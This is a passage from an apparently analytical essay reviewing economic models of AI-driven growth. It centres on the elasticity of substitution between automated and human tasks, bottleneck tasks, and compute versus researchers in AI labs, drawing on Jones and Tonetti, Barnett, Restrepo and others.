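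Jones and Tonetti also estimate how much of past growth came from machines doing a wider range of tasks. Since 1950, machines in US businesses have improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people have. But if firms had given machines no new tasks after 1950, the economy would have lost at least 87 percent of its growth in total factor productivity up to 2023, because machines would have kept improving at tasks that mattered less and less.

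The estimates are sensitive to the rate of automation and to σ. To find out how many tasks machines had taken over in each decade, Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT's Deep Research to list the essential tasks in each sector and label them. If the true rate of automation was half of what Deep Research reported, the estimate of 3.6 points falls to 0.1. If σ is 0.5 instead of 0.3, the lost growth rises to 134 percent of actual growth.

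Their forecasts depend even more on assumptions. If AI continues the historical pattern, growth is still only 2.5 percent in 2075, and income per person in 2060 is 13 percent above its earlier trend. If machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth approaches 10 percent by 2040, and income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. In the slower forecast, whether machines eventually take over every task or leave 3 percent to people forever makes almost no difference for 75 years, so growth figures would be a very slow way to find out whether AI was becoming fully general.

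*Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) attributes much of the gap between the two camps to weak links. Besides σ, one part of the disagreement is how fast Φ will rise. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) reports that the fastest scenario in Jones's work now has growth of 13 percent by 2040, but predicts at least 30 percent on the grounds that automation will happen sooner. The blog Conversable Economist, in *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), agrees with Jones that AI can improve very quickly while total growth hardly changes.

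Charles Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, adds that weak links may delay the benefits of AI but bring its dangers sooner. Someone could attack the financial system with an AI that is superhuman only at software, because breaking one link requires a much less general system than strengthening all of them.

### Remote work and the pandemic

Matthew Barnett's *Consequences of automating remote work* (Epoch AI, 2025) estimates what would happen if AI could do everything that people can do from home, and reaches a far more optimistic conclusion. Barnett had GPT-4o label the tasks in a US government database of occupations and found that about 34 percent could be done remotely. The five most important tasks could all be done remotely in only 13 percent of occupations, so few jobs would disappear completely.

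Barnett used the COVID-19 pandemic to estimate σ between remote and in-person work. About a third of US workers switched to working from home, but GDP fell by only about 9 percent between late 2019 and the second quarter of 2020. Fitting a CES function to data since 2008 gave a σ of 12.9, which he says readers should take with a "huge grain of salt". He also looked at substitution between skilled and unskilled workers, for which a review of 682 estimates suggests a value of about 4 after correcting for publication bias. For a pessimistic case, he used 0.5, a value economists use for food and other goods.

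He then multiplied the supply of remote work by 100 to 1,000 and assumed that half of the displaced workers would move to in-person tasks. GDP roughly doubles with σ = 0.5 and, he says, grows more than tenfold with σ = 10. For σ = 10, his formula gives growth of about 30 times if remote work increases 100-fold and about 300 times if it increases 1,000-fold.

The pandemic is poor evidence for such a high σ. The tasks that moved online were the ones best suited to it, and government spending supported the economy at the same time. More fundamentally, an accountant who works from home still produces accounts, so the switch showed that people could do the same work in a different place, not that more accounts could make up for a shortage of plumbing.

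Barnett acknowledges another explanation, that much more work could always have been done remotely and people went to the office for a small gain in productivity. He thinks this would barely change his conclusion, because AI could then take over more of the economy. But the effect would be much larger. If 60 percent of work could be done remotely and σ were 0.5, the limit would be 2.5 times current output, or about 6 times if all displaced workers moved to work that can't be done remotely.

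Even a correct estimate of σ may not hold for a thousandfold change. Suppose patients don't care whether they get a video appointment or a home visit. A video appointment takes 0.9 hours of remote work and 0.1 hours of in-person work, and a home visit takes the reverse. With 50 hours of each kind of work, a clinic can provide 100 appointments. If it gets another 100 hours of remote work, it can provide 200 appointments by doing a larger share of them by video. Each extra remote hour adds one appointment, as an extra in-person hour would, so the two kinds of work look like perfect substitutes.

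That stops at 450 remote hours. By then the clinic provides 500 video appointments and no home visits, and every in-person hour is in use, so more remote hours add no appointments. Someone who had estimated σ from the earlier data would have predicted that a thousandfold increase in remote hours would yield about 50,000 appointments, but the clinic would provide only 500.

### Which tasks hold back the rest

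Kording and Marinescu (2025), in *(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work*, object to using the same σ for all pairs of tasks. They divide production into an intelligence sector, which covers anything people can do without being physically present, and a physical sector. AI substitutes easily for people within the intelligence sector, but neither sector can easily replace the other. Better teaching materials still require a teacher and a classroom, and better control software can't make a car factory run faster than its machines allow. The return to more intelligence therefore shrinks as AI grows, no matter how fast it grows.

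They count a task as physical if someone has to be there to do it, which differs from the usual division between mental and manual work. Surgery and arguing a case in court are therefore physical, even though both take a great deal of thought. As a result, a test of reasoning or knowledge could overstate how much of a surgeon's job AI could take over.

Some of their evidence is weaker than the argument. They note that people with higher IQs aren't proportionately more successful, but this concerns the value of making one worker smarter, and AI could also provide many more workers of ordinary intelligence. They take σ between the sectors from an estimate of substitution between capital and labor in manufacturing, which may differ from substitution between the sectors. They also accept that technology could gradually turn physical tasks into virtual ones, which would make substitution easier.

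Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't Be Missed*, distinguishes bottleneck work from accessory work. Producing energy is probably a bottleneck, because an economy can't keep growing unless energy production grows or energy becomes ever more valuable. Fine dining may be accessory, since everything else could grow indefinitely without it. A CES function with σ below 1 makes every task essential, so it can't represent accessory work. Two AI technologies that can each do 90 percent of tasks would have the same Φ, but one that can't do fine dining could have a much larger effect than one that can't produce energy. Restrepo can't say in advance which tasks are bottlenecks and which are accessory, because that depends on future tastes and problems.

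### When AI can do everything

The argument over σ matters only while there are still tasks AI cannot do. *Taking AGI Literally* (Cunningham, draft, April 2026) defines AGI as AI that can do every task any human can do, including physical tasks through a robot. By this definition, AGI has not arrived if a task that people have to do is still a bottleneck. Cunningham therefore reads Jones and Tonetti's modest forecasts as predictions that AGI is decades away, and asks why they are so confident.

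To show what AGI would mean, he imagines 100 million AI workers whose number doubles every year. He says that in a standard model where labor has an exponent of two thirds, doubling the effective labor force in a year would raise output by a third. The correct figure is about 59 percent, because 2^(2/3) is about 1.59. Growth would be faster still as capital accumulated.

The models support his view of this case. In Jones and Tonetti's simulations, growth explodes if machines take over every task, and in Korinek and Suh's model σ drops out of the formula. So the last few percent of tasks matter a great deal. In the example with σ = 0.5, the tenfold or hundredfold limit that applies when 90 percent of tasks are automated disappears at 100 percent. The definition of AGI therefore matters too, because OpenAI's requires AI to outperform humans only at "most" economically valuable work, and a system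 could meet it and still leave many weak links.

Even if AI could do every task, the supply of inputs would still limit output, at least at first. Restrepo finds that once AI does all the bottleneck work, output becomes proportional to compute plus the compute equivalent of human labor, so it grows about as fast as compute. Cunningham expects land, energy and minerals to limit growth eventually. Making AI better at more tasks would remove these limits only if the AI found ways to produce or save the inputs.

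### Compute and researchers

Substitution matters within AI research too, because researchers need compute for their experiments. OpenAI reportedly spent about $700 million on salaries and $1 billion on research compute in 2024. With σ = 0.5, Jones and Tonetti's formula implies that an unlimited supply of free AI researchers, using the same compute, would make research only 1.7 times as fast. With σ at 1 or more, the speedup would have no such limit.

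One attempt to estimate this σ compared what AI laboratories bought as prices changed. If a laboratory gets as much research as it can for its money, then

compute per researcher = constant × (wage ÷ price of compute)^σ

The estimated elasticity of substitution between researchers and compute depended on how the analysis measured compute. The estimate was above 1 for raw compute, which suggests that the two are substitutes, but below 1, suggesting complements, when the analysis used the number of experiments that the compute could run at the scale of the most advanced models.

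The same data can give different values of σ, depending on whether we measure compute or experiments. Suppose compute becomes ten times cheaper relative to wages, and laboratories respond by buying 100 times as much of it per researcher. Since 100 is 10 squared, σ is 2 for compute. But suppose also that the largest models, and experiments at their scale, now take 1,000 times as much compute. Each experiment is then 100 times more expensive relative to wages, and each researcher can run only a tenth as many. Because the price rose a hundredfold and the quantity fell tenfold, σ is 0.5 for experiments.

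The right measure depends on how much researchers can learn from small experiments. If small models reliably show which ideas work in large ones, raw compute is closer to the right measure. But the transformer's advantage grew with compute, so small experiments would have understated its value. Both versions also assume that laboratories can adjust quickly and pay the same price for every unit, but laboratories can't hire researchers as fast as they want, and large buyers of chips may get discounts. The elasticity could also change. If it started above 1 and fell below 1 as AI researchers multiplied, progress would accelerate, then slow down.

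### What past data can show about σ

Every estimate of σ depends on how tasks are grouped. The estimates for capital and labor, skilled and unskilled workers, and food and other goods use different groupings, and none separates the work AI can do from the work it can't. That boundary also moves as AI improves. Suppose AI can write code but not test it. Testing is then part of the remaining work, and more code is a poor substitute for it. Once AI can do both, the remaining work might be mostly nursing and construction, which may be easier or harder to replace with software. An estimate made before that change would use an outdated grouping.

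A sector's share of the economy is a useful clue to σ, but it can be misleading. Farming's share of US GDP fell to 1 or 2 percent as machines took over the work, which one would expect if σ is below 1. British textiles grew in importance during the Industrial Revolution, and Barnett takes this as a sign that σ can be above 1. But Britain sold much of its cloth abroad, so its textile industry could grow without cloth replacing other goods at home.

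New tasks are harder to model. If all tasks are essential, adding one can make a model economy poorer. For example, with σ = 0.5 and no adjustment of the weights, two tasks that each produce 1 unit give a total of 1 ÷ (1 + 1), or 0.5, and a third task lowers this to 0.33. Inventing the computer would then reduce output, because it adds the task of repairing computers. Jones and Tonetti avoid this by assuming that the tasks never change and that people only invent new procedures for them. For example, people first tilled the soil by hand, then with an ox and a plow, and now with a GPS-guided tractor. This describes farming reasonably well, but it counts the invention as higher productivity, so it can't show how well something entirely new would substitute for older work.

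Korinek and Suh argue instead that new jobs only recombine small tasks that people have always done. Writing prompts for an AI system, for instance, involves deciding what one wants, writing it down and judging the result. If they are right, a model needs only a fixed set of tasks. However, employers pay people for whole jobs, so the small tasks have no separate wages or prices from which to estimate σ between them.

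Even with a fixed set of tasks, σ can't be separated from the speed of automation using the national accounts alone. In Jones and Tonetti's model, automation adds x/(1 − σ) to the growth of labor's measured productivity, where x is the percentage of the remaining human tasks that machines take over each year. They estimate x at 1.7 percent for US businesses, which with σ = 0.3 adds about 2.4 points a year. If σ were 0.5 and x only 1.2 percent, the contribution would also be about 2.4 points. Telling the two cases apart requires observing x directly, which takes a consistent record of which tasks machines could do in each year.
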